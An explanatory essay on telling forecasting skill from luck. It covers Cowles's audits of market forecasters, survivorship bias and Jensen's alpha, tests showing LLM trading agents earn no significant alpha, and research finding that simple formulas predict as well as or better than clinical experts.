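Cowles discounted the best long record he studied, which beat the half-invested investor by 6.02% a year, because it was the best of 11.

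The best record in a group can be the result of luck alone, so an auditor who picks it out afterwards can mistake luck for skill. Suppose 11 people forecast without skill and their results scatter around the average in a bell curve, with about two-thirds falling within one standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of the average. A person the auditor names in advance has an expected result equal to the average, while the best of the 11 has an expected result about 1.6 standard deviations above it. The expected best result rises with the number of records, to about 1.9 standard deviations above the average for 24 records, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

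Cowles's best forecaster did about as well as the best of a group of random guessers would. If an agency told its followers at random each week to be wholly in shares or wholly in cash, they would gain or lose half the market's move relative to an investor who was always half in shares. If share prices had a volatility of 30% a year, a rough figure for that turbulent period, the followers' lead would have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points after one year. Good and bad years partly cancel, so over 15½ years the standard deviation of the average annual lead falls to 15 / √15.5, or 3.8 points. The best of 11 such agencies would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations ahead, which is 6 points a year, or a little less after compounding.

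This estimate is crude because the real agencies often advised a middle course, which narrows the spread, and four of them had shorter records, which widens it. Still, luck could plausibly have produced a lead of 6% a year for 15 years, even though such a lead sounds like proof of skill.

An auditor can allow for the selection of the best forecaster by requiring a stronger result. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as good less than 5% of the time. If 11 unskilled forecasters each take that test, there is a 43% chance that at least one will pass. To cut this chance to 5%, the auditor has to require a result about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, instead of the usual 1.64.

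### Missing failures

That correction works only if the auditor knows how many forecasters there were at the start. Unsuccessful investment funds tend to close, and many databases then drop their histories. The distortion caused by leaving failures out of a sample is called survivorship bias.

Suppose 50 funds beat the market by 2% in a year and 50 trail it by 2%, so the average fund matches the market. If ten of the losers close and vanish from the database, the remaining 90 appear to have beaten the market by 0.22% on average, although no fund's return has changed. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite estimates that this survivorship bias distorts annual returns by between 0.1% and 0.9%. That is small compared with the ups and downs of a single year, but large enough to make a group of managers with no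 skill appear to have a little.

Survivorship can also make funds' success seem to persist from year to year. High-risk funds that lose heavily tend to close, so a researcher looking back sees mostly the ones that won both this year and last.

### Alpha

In a rising market, a fund that takes more risk will usually earn more, whether or not its manager can predict anything. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, proposed a way of separating the two. His test fits this equation to a fund's yearly returns:

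R(fund) − R(safe) = α + β × [R(market) − R(safe)] + error

R(safe) is the return on a safe investment, which in Jensen's study was a one-year government bond. Beta (β) measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, so a fund with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much as the market. Alpha (α) is the return left over once the equation has accounted for the market.

Suppose the safe bond pays 3%, the market returns 10%, and a fund with a beta of 0.5 returns 8%. Anyone could have taken the same risk by putting half their money in the market and half in the bond, and they would have earned 6.5%. The fund therefore has an alpha of 1.5%, even though it did worse than the market.

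Jensen applied the test to 115 American mutual funds. Their average beta was 0.84, so they were less risky than the market, and a direct comparison with it would have been unfair to them. Even after adjusting for risk, the average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses, and 76 of the 115 funds had a negative alpha. When Jensen added the funds' management expenses back in, the average rose to −0.4%. For 1955 to 1964, the years for which he had actual expense figures, it was −0.1%, and 60 funds had a positive alpha. Before expenses, the managers chose shares about as well as someone picking at random, and the expenses lowered their customers' returns.

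To judge single funds, Jensen divided each fund's alpha by its standard error, a measure of how far luck could have moved the estimate. The resulting t-statistic is usually considered significant if it is above about 2 or below about −2. Fourteen funds were below −2. Only three had significantly positive alphas, with t-statistics of 1.88, 1.89 and 2.03. Counting 1.88 as significant requires a looser standard, which about six funds would have met by luck alone. The best fund, a utilities fund run by Franklin, had an alpha of 5.8% a year and the t-statistic of 2.03. If all 115 funds had been unskilled, the highest t-statistic would have been about 2.5 on average.

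Jensen found little sign of skill, even though two features of his study favored the managers. He included only funds with complete data for 1955 to 1964, which left out any that closed during the decade. He also showed that his method would exaggerate the alpha of a manager who could predict the whole market's movements.

### Hamilton's second audit

Cowles did his work before anyone had defined alpha. He rated Hamilton poorly for earning 12% a year when the index earned 15.5%, but Hamilton's followers were often out of the market, so they took much less risk.

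Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, re-examined Hamilton's editorials and found that Cowles's own evidence supported the opposite conclusion. From 1902 to 1929, Hamilton's advice had a positive alpha and a high Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe rate divided by the volatility. Catherine Shalen, an economist at the Chicago Board of Trade, reports their alpha estimate as 4.04% and adds that a portfolio following Hamilton was less volatile than one fully invested in the index.

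A forecaster can trail the market by 3.5 points a year and still have a positive alpha. Suppose that safe bills paid 4% in those years and that following Hamilton gave a beta of 0.4 (both figures are invented). An investor who took the same risk with no foresight would have earned 4% + 0.4 × (15.5% − 4%) = 8.6%, which is 3.4 points less than Hamilton's 12%.

Robert Rhea, who himself used the Dow Theory to forecast the market, published a similar objection in 1933, according to Dimand and Veloce. Cowles's finding that Hamilton was right on only 45 of 90 changes of direction also depends on how one counts. *Classic Research*, LeCompte's summary of the 1998 study, reports that about 60% of Hamilton's calls were right.

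Cowles's mistake affects his audits of the publications less, because the baselines he used there were also partly out of the market.

The re-analysis doesn't show that Hamilton's method would work for anyone else. Hamilton was the most famous user of the Dow Theory, and lucky forecasters are more likely to become famous. To test the theory apart from Hamilton himself, Brown and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to imitate his calls, and ran it on later prices. LeCompte reports that the strategy still reduced volatility after 1929, but that trading costs would have ruled out large excess returns.

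### The forty-year record

Cowles found one forecaster whose success he couldn't attribute entirely to luck. The best of the 11 publications had been forecasting since 1903, so he extended its record back to that year, this time counting dividends, brokerage charges and interest on idle cash. An investor who followed its forecasts for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, turning a dollar into about $200. Simply holding the shares in the Dow Jones index would have earned 10.9% a year, turning a dollar into about $63.

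This is stronger evidence than the 15-year record. Cowles had picked the agency for its results after 1928, so his choice could not have biased its results from before then. The agency also seems to have been out of the market some of the time, since Cowles credited it with interest on idle funds. Adjusting for risk, as Brown and colleagues did for Hamilton, would probably improve its record further.

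However, only an agency that stays in business for 40 years can have a 40-year record, and Cowles could not audit rivals that had failed in 1907. This agency's followers would also have lost about 3% a year from the autumn of 1909 to the spring of 1915, and gained little or nothing from 1937 to 1943, though share prices fell over both periods. Cowles added that capital gains tax under 1944 law might take most of the advantage.

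Three people had written the forecasts in turn, and the later ones said they were disciples of their predecessors. They believed that price movements tend to continue, so they followed the market after it turned instead of trying to predict the turn. This resembles the Dow Theory, but Cowles didn't name the agency. He also couldn't test its rules directly, because the forecasters had never stated them precisely enough for two people to apply them and be sure of getting the same answer.

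In 1937 Cowles and Herbert Jones counted how often a rise in share prices followed a rise, or a fall followed a fall. They called these "sequences" and changes of direction "reversals". If prices moved like a tossed coin, the two would be about equally common. In monthly prices from 1836 to 1935, they found 748 sequences and 450 reversals, so prices kept moving in the same direction the next month about 62% of the time. Coin tossing would give about 599 sequences with a standard deviation of 17.3, and the real count was more than eight standard deviations above that. They estimated that a trader could have used the pattern to gain 6.7% a year after brokerage costs, on top of dividends and interest.

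Cowles acknowledged as a weakness that he and Jones had chosen the month as their unit after trying intervals from 20 minutes to ten years, which is another case of selecting the best record. The prices had a more serious problem.

A monthly price series can record either the price on one day of each month, such as the last, or the average over the month. Suppose a share costs $100 throughout January, jumps to $110 in the middle of February and stays there through March. The monthly averages are $100, $105 and $110. The share rose once, but the averages show two rises in a row, which Cowles and Jones would have counted as a sequence.

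*Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) shows that averaging can make random price changes look correlated. Suppose a price moves up or down at random every day. The change from January's average to February's and the change from February's to March's both depend partly on February's daily moves, so they are positively correlated. When each average covers many days, the correlation is close to 0.25. Two changes with that correlation have the same sign about 58% of the time if they follow a bell curve. Averaging alone could therefore account for most of the gap between the 50% expected in a random market and the 62.5% that Cowles and Jones found.

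Cowles published his own revision in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Dimand and Veloce say that the 1937 result was "in part an artifact" of averaging. This arithmetic is consistent with their view because it leaves four or five points unexplained. The correction weakens Cowles's explanation of the 40-year record more than the record itself, because he calculated the agency's gains and losses forecast by forecast from the Dow Jones index.

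### AI trading agents

Several research groups and companies have built trading agents on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. At each decision, the software gives the model current prices and news, then places the trades the model outputs. Like the newsletters of the 1920s, these agents often have impressive records.

*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University let several models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the main index gained 36.9%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Tsinghua group found most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of share.

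Many of the earlier tests were very small. TradingAgents, a system that assigns models the roles of analyst, trader and risk manager, was tested on three shares for three months. FinMem, which gives a model a layered memory of past events, was tested on five shares for six months. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 61.8%, while the share fell by 20.5%. When Li and colleagues reran the test, the gain was 19.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o.

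Li and colleagues then extended the tests to 2004 to 2024. They first tested only famous companies such as Tesla and Netflix, which is a biased choice because everybody now knows that those companies succeeded. Next, they chose shares by fixed rules from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later disappeared. The table gives average annual returns for FinMem, a rival agent called FinAgent, and an investor who bought and held the same shares.

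| Shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Five chosen at random each time | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Recent winners | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

The agents did best on Tesla, the share that FinMem's reputation was based on. On shares chosen at random, both did worse than buying and holding. On recent winners, FinAgent had an alpha of 6.57% a year, but luck would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. No agent had a significant alpha in any of the reported tests. The models' training data may also have covered these years, which would have helped them, so their poor results are stronger evidence against skill.

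### Ninety-one runs

Wang's test, rta-bench-1, is closer to what Cowles might have designed with modern tools. Six models traded 56 large American companies through three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each model could buy or sell once a week, could hold at most ten shares, and paid realistic trading costs. Wang repeated runs with different random seeds because a model can give different answers to the same question. The analysis covered 91 runs.

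The table shows the average returns of the six models in runs that hid company names and dates. The index fund follows the S&P 500, and the trend rule buys and sells based on moving averages of past prices.

| Period | Index fund | Trend rule | Six models, worst to best | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
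| 2020 | +17.2% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, but they did it by keeping more than half their money out of shares. In 2020 they moved out of shares too late and back in too slowly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Wang calculated alpha with four factors instead of Jensen's one. Besides the market, the equation adjusts for the returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners, because a portfolio that leans towards any of these can do well without skill in choosing individual shares. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79.

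A single run could hardly have shown a significant alpha, though. With about a year of data, the standard error was 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. With returns that noisy, detecting an alpha of 3% would take about 23 years of data. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models' choices added nothing and may have lost money.

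Individual decisions offer a larger sample, because the runs contained 9,101 of them. For each one, Wang swapped the share for a random share from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. This refines Cowles's playing cards, since the random investor copies the agent's timing and choice of industry and differs only in the company. The agents ranked on average at the 54th percentile among their random copies, where unskilled agents would average the 50th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, where four or five would be expected at each end by luck.

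Luck also makes rankings of models unreliable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Wang's list of shares has a survivorship problem of its own, because it contains today's largest companies. Someone who held all 56 in equal amounts would have gained 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the index fund's return, because the list left out companies that later shrank. This also inflates the trend rule's return, but the agents chose from the same list and did much worse.

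### Tomorrow's news

Simulated trading on past prices, or backtesting, can accidentally give an agent information from the future. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4:00 p.m., and at 4:05 it reports unexpectedly high profits. The next day the shares open at $105 and close at $104.90. A researcher who matches headlines to prices by calendar date will pair the news with the $100 closing price, so the simulated trader buys at $100, sells at $104.90 and makes 4.9%. Nobody could have made that trade, because the news came out after the market closed. A real trader who acted on the headline would have bought at $105 and lost ten cents a share.

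Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys a company's stock for one day after a headline that it has beaten expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after the opposite news. When headlines were matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When each headline was released at the minute it was published and trades were made at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 1.03% per trade when matched by date and lost 0.083% when released on time. Without them, even the date-matched rule would have lost about 0.15% per trade.

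All five models that traded more than a few times also favored shares with positive headlines, but the news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns. In a further experiment, Wang gave two of the models either no headlines or another company's headlines, and neither change made their returns measurably worse.

Checking for such leaks is error-prone. Wang's software replaced everything after a chosen day with random data and replayed the run. If anything the agent had received up to that day changed, information was leaking from the future. To test the check, Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs. The first version missed 12, all in 2026, because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. Once Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48.

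### Models that remember the market

A language model may also have learned the outcomes during training. This is a form of temporal leakage, which also affects tests that ask AI systems to forecast past events. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. Its guesses were much less accurate for periods after its training data ended. Yet the model did not seem to use this information when trading, and its forecasts were no better when it could see the companies' real names.

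Memory may have mattered more in a different task. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents that traded around companies' earnings announcements, and most of them simply bought. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, bought before at least 589 of 598 announcements, so it earned about what always buying would have earned. Four of the 34 versions of the agents had t-statistics of 2 or more, while luck alone would produce one or two such results. All four had seen the companies' real names. After the researchers compared the agents with simple rules and corrected for the number of tests, no advantage was close to statistically significant.

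These results come mostly from small and mid-size models. The six models Wang tested ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not include the strongest available in November 2026. Each answered once per decision, using public prices and headlines, without tools or long memory. A stronger model that could do its own research might trade better, and so might one with private data.

Some evidence on stronger models comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which studied six months of agents trading cryptocurrencies with real money. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in their first 24 hours, but almost half of those ended in a loss. A fixed rule for when to take profits and cut losses would have recovered 0.39% per position. The researchers also gave 416 of the recorded situations to a group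 of frontier models, the most capable at the time, and could not tell which made better decisions. Because this test compared the models only with each other, it doesn't show whether any of them would have beaten a random trader.

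## Do experts predict better than a simple formula?

Cowles compared market forecasters with luck and with an investor who ignored them. Experts who make predictions about individual people can also be compared with a formula. A parole board, for example, has a file of facts about each prisoner, and a clerk could add up the same facts by a fixed rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed the evidence on which method predicts better.

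Clinical prediction, in Meehl's sense, means combining the facts of a case by informal judgement. Doctors, deans and parole officers all do it. Mechanical prediction means combining the facts by a fixed rule, table or equation. Either method can use any kind of fact. For example, a psychologist can interpret test scores informally, and a clerk can enter a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" into a formula as a 1.

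### What makes a comparison fair

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate Meehl's two main ground rules for comparing experts with formulas. The expert and the formula should work from the same data, and the formula must not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to test it. Cross-validation on new cases satisfies the second rule, as does giving every fact the same weight, since there are then no weights to fit.

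The expert and the formula must also predict the same outcome for the same people, so the expert can't answer "doubtful" on the hard cases if the formula has to cover everyone.

Researchers have often broken the rule of equal information, nearly always by giving the expert more. Suppose a counselor sees a student's test scores and also interviews him, while the formula uses only the scores. If the formula predicts better, the unequal information can't explain why, because the counselor had the scores too. If the counselor predicts better, he may be better at combining facts, or he may have learned something useful in the interview. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by coding the counselor's impressions as numbers and adding them to the formula.

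In a 1989 study of intensive care patients, a specialist who had examined them made better predictions than APACHE-II, a points system based on measurements of a patient's condition. But Dawes and colleagues note that a later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would live to leave the hospital.

### Parolees, freshmen and psychiatric patients

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was the 1928 study in which Burgess built his points table for parole. He studied 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, including the type of crime, the length of the sentence, the prisoner's age and his father's nationality, and gave each parolee one point for every factor that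 favored success. Burgess already knew how the paroles had turned out, but Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters, because he fitted no weights and had a very large sample.

Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives Meehl's figures for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. Their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also classed an unknown number of men as doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

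The predictions of failure are more informative than the predictions of success, because if about three-quarters of all parolees succeeded, always predicting success would have roughly matched the count's 76%.

Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist, ran a stricter test with 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades from an equation that used only high school rank and a college aptitude score. The equation came from an earlier group of students, so it was being tested on new cases. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, also predicted the grades. They had the same two facts, along with other test scores, a personality inventory, notes from a preliminary interview and an eight-page form about subjects such as hobbies and the books at home. They then interviewed the students themselves.

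Sarbin compared the methods by correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly with the outcomes and 0 when the two are unrelated. Among the 89 women, the counselors scored 0.69 and the equation 0.70. Among the 73 men, the counselors scored 0.35 and the equation 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the gap for the men significant, but Meehl had found no significant difference in his book, which seems the safer reading with only 73 men. Even a tie is a poor result for the counselors, who had the clerk's two numbers plus an interview and a thick file.

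Wittman found a far larger gap in a 1941 study. Hospital staff predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, and Wittman made the same predictions with a 30-item scale. She chose the weights by judgement, based on how important earlier studies had found each item. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl give the share of correct predictions for each outcome, and the last row here combines them.

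| Actual outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| **All patients** | **45%** | **81%** | **343** |

Someone who predicted "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41% of the time, so the psychiatrists barely beat the base rate. The staff also judged the outcomes after treatment and may have remembered their predictions, which could have raised their accuracy. The scale's 81% is surprisingly high for a choice among five categories. Grove and Meehl don't explain how Wittman turned scores into categories, and if she set the cut-off points after seeing the results, the scale had an unfair advantage.

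Parole boards still relied on interviews half a century after Burgess. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania inmates interviewed for parole in 1977 and 1978. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, and none of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would. The highest correlation was 0.06. An equation using three facts (the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

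### From 20 studies to 136

In 1954, Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its researchers had made a statistical error.

Some of the studies counted as ties had close results. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 students. All four sets of predictions had correlations with actual grades in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second. In a larger study by Melton, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen after interviewing them for about an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not by a significant margin.

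Meehl drew a cautious conclusion because nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. He also warned that the best clinician in a study might be only the "momentarily luckiest fellow" in the group. Cowles had suspected the same of his best forecaster.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed a larger group of studies, separating how people collect facts from how they combine them. In some of these studies, the experts saw the formula's prediction before making their own. Dawes and colleagues cite Sawyer's review among the evidence that experts who try to improve on a formula usually do worse than the formula alone. Melton had found hints of this in his counselors. In a later experiment, researchers asked people to pick which of two baseball players had won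 a Most Valuable Player award and told them that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than novices, apparently because they used this rule less often, and both groups would have done better by always following it. However, researchers have tested experts working with a formula's prediction in only a few settings.

The largest review is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by William Grove and four colleagues, published in full in 2000. They collected 136 studies of health and human behavior with 617 comparisons. The experts included psychiatrists, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical prediction about the same people. They left out studies in which each side had facts the other lacked, and comparisons in which only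 the experts could decline to predict. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had more information than the formula, and they never had less.

The reviewers then had to compare studies that reported hit rates with studies that reported correlations. They converted each hit rate p to arcsin(√p) and each correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], then subtracted the clinicians' figure from the formula's. These conversions stretch the upper end of each scale, where improvement is harder. A rise from 50% to 60% correct becomes a gain of about 0.1, as does a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors. A rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.57 is also a gain of about 0.1.

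If a study had several clinicians or several formulas, the reviewers used the median difference across all pairs of clinician and formula, so that one lucky clinician or especially good formula could not decide the result. They counted any study with a difference of less than 0.1 in either direction as a tie.

The 2000 paper counted 63 studies that favored the formula, 8 that favored the clinicians and 65 ties. (Grove and Meehl's 1996 summary of the same work had 64, 8 and 64.) If the methods were equally good, the 71 studies that weren't ties should have split about evenly, but 63 to 8 is more than six standard deviations from that. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information, which is plausible but hard to test with so few cases.

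Clinicians tied with the formula in nearly half the studies, so Grove and Meehl make this literature sound more one-sided than it is when they call it "almost 100% consistent". But a tie still favors the formula where it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

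### Models of the judges

Formulas do well partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts. A psychologist who reads the same file on two different days may rate it differently because he is tired, bored or distracted. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula that imitated a psychologist could therefore predict better than the psychologist.

Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients, roughly half of them as psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He built these models without using the diagnoses,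 so they had no information about the patients that the psychologists lacked.

The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and Goldberg's models of the psychologists averaged 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the psychologist they modeled. When Goldberg built the models from only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 79% of the time. Grove and Meehl write that every model beat its psychologist, but in Goldberg's results this happened only in one group of 200 patients.

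An equation that psychologists had developed a few years earlier shows where the gain came from:

r(judge) = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

r(model) = G × E

E (0.46) is the highest correlation with the diagnoses that any weighted sum of the 11 scores can reach. J (0.77 on average) is how closely a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings. G (0.68) is how well the psychologist's weights agree with the best weights. C (0.08) is how strongly the part of the psychologist's judgement that no weighted sum can reproduce is related to the part of the diagnoses that no weighted sum can predict.

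The models therefore scored 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. A psychologist who departs from his own weights keeps only 0.77 of that, or 0.24, which is a loss of 0.07. The last term of the equation adds back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. So some of the departures reflected real insight into the patients, but overall they reduced accuracy.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes much of the inconsistency, because their bad days rarely coincide. The averaged ratings scored 0.35 and a model of them scored 0.33, so modeling no longer helped. However, a hospital would need 29 psychologists to read every file. A simple rule that adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two others scored 0.44, better than the best psychologist's 0.39. Goldberg had tried many rules in earlier work, so this one may have scored well partly because he selected it from so many.

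### Equal weights

Goldberg's models beat the psychologists, but that doesn't show that the psychologists' weights were especially good. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the weights with random ones, drawing 10,000 sets for each prediction problem. They kept only the direction of each factor, so better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by Dawes, reports the results. The table gives correlations between the predictions and the outcomes. "Fitted weights" are the weights that work best on one set of cases, tested on others.

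| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
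| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, in every row except the last. The models therefore worked mostly because they added up relevant facts consistently. Equal weights did better than random weights, and better than the fitted weights in three of the four problems where Dawes gives both.

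To see how equal weights work, consider two graduate school applicants whom Dawes describes. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, and a college grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would give 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades would hardly count. The scores first have to be standardized by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the average test score is 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 (all four figures are invented).

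| | Applicant with the higher test score | Applicant with the higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | (750 − 650) / 75 = +1.33 | (680 − 650) / 75 = +0.40 |
| Grades | (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.25 = −0.80 | (3.7 − 3.5) / 0.25 = +0.80 |
| **Sum** | **+0.53** | **+1.20** |

With equal weights, the applicant with the better grades comes out ahead. If the test score counted twice as much as grades, the other applicant would lead, 1.87 to 1.60. The choice of weights can matter for two particular people, but it matters much less over a whole pool of applicants. Even if test scores and grades were unrelated, the two sets of weights would produce rankings with a correlation of 0.95.

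Adding up several weak indicators can produce a fairly good one. Suppose three standardized indicators each have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome and 0.20 with one another. Their sum then has a correlation of (3 × 0.30) / √(3 + 6 × 0.20), or 0.44, with the outcome.

Fitted weights should in principle predict better than equal ones, but they also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per factor to do better on new cases. The Illinois researchers had 90 students and ten factors, or nine cases per factor, and equal weights predicted better. Goldberg had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 cases per score, and fitted weights did much better, 0.46 to 0.34. Equal weights are a sensible choice when data are scarce, but they are noticeably less accurate when data are plentiful. In the meta-analysis, fitted equations also gave the best results. Plain sums of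 raw scores did less well, which fits Dawes's warning that adding scores without standardizing them makes no sense.

The ellipses come from a laboratory task in which people learned to estimate the "value" of each ellipse from its size, elongation and grayness. The experimenters calculated the value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

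One of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex. He thought of it when a doctor in a bar challenged him to predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. A colleague had data on 42 couples, 30 of them happy. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only two of the happy couples did. The formula was therefore right about 40 couples, while calling every couple happy would have been right about 30. However, the same partner had counted the fights and reported on the marriage, so an unhappy partner may have noticed more fights.

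### What experts add

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction they point, but bad at combining them. The formulas in these studies depended on that knowledge. Someone had to know that earlier convictions matter for predicting parole outcomes, and Wittman's scale used the psychiatrists' impressions of their patients.

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn tested how well experts judge individual features separately from how well they combine those judgments into a prediction. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated several features of each biopsy and its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival, though only modestly. The doctors had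 noticed useful information in the biopsies but lost it when they made their overall ratings.

Dawes used this division of labor on the graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon. In the table above, the committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, based on just 23 students. A cut-off on a formula would have removed 55% of applicants without losing anyone the committee had accepted. Before adopting it, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly included some below it who seemed to have special strengths. None received a high enough rating to have a chance of admission. The trial showed that the formula could save the committee work, but not whether the rejected applicants would have done well, because nobody admitted them.

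That gap in the evidence also makes it hard for experts to learn from experience. An admissions officer never finds out how the people he turned away would have done, and an accepted student may succeed because the program is good. Someone building a formula can at least work from a complete list of cases with known outcomes. Few clinicians keep such a list, so they may remember their successes and forget their mistakes.

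Better feedback alone does not seem to make experts as accurate as a formula. In an earlier experiment by Goldberg, judges learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each MMPI profile, 861 times, and still did not come close to the accuracy of a simple equation that gave four scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl found conflicting evidence on feedback. Where it helped, weaker clinicians moved closer to the better ones, but the better ones still did not beat the formula.

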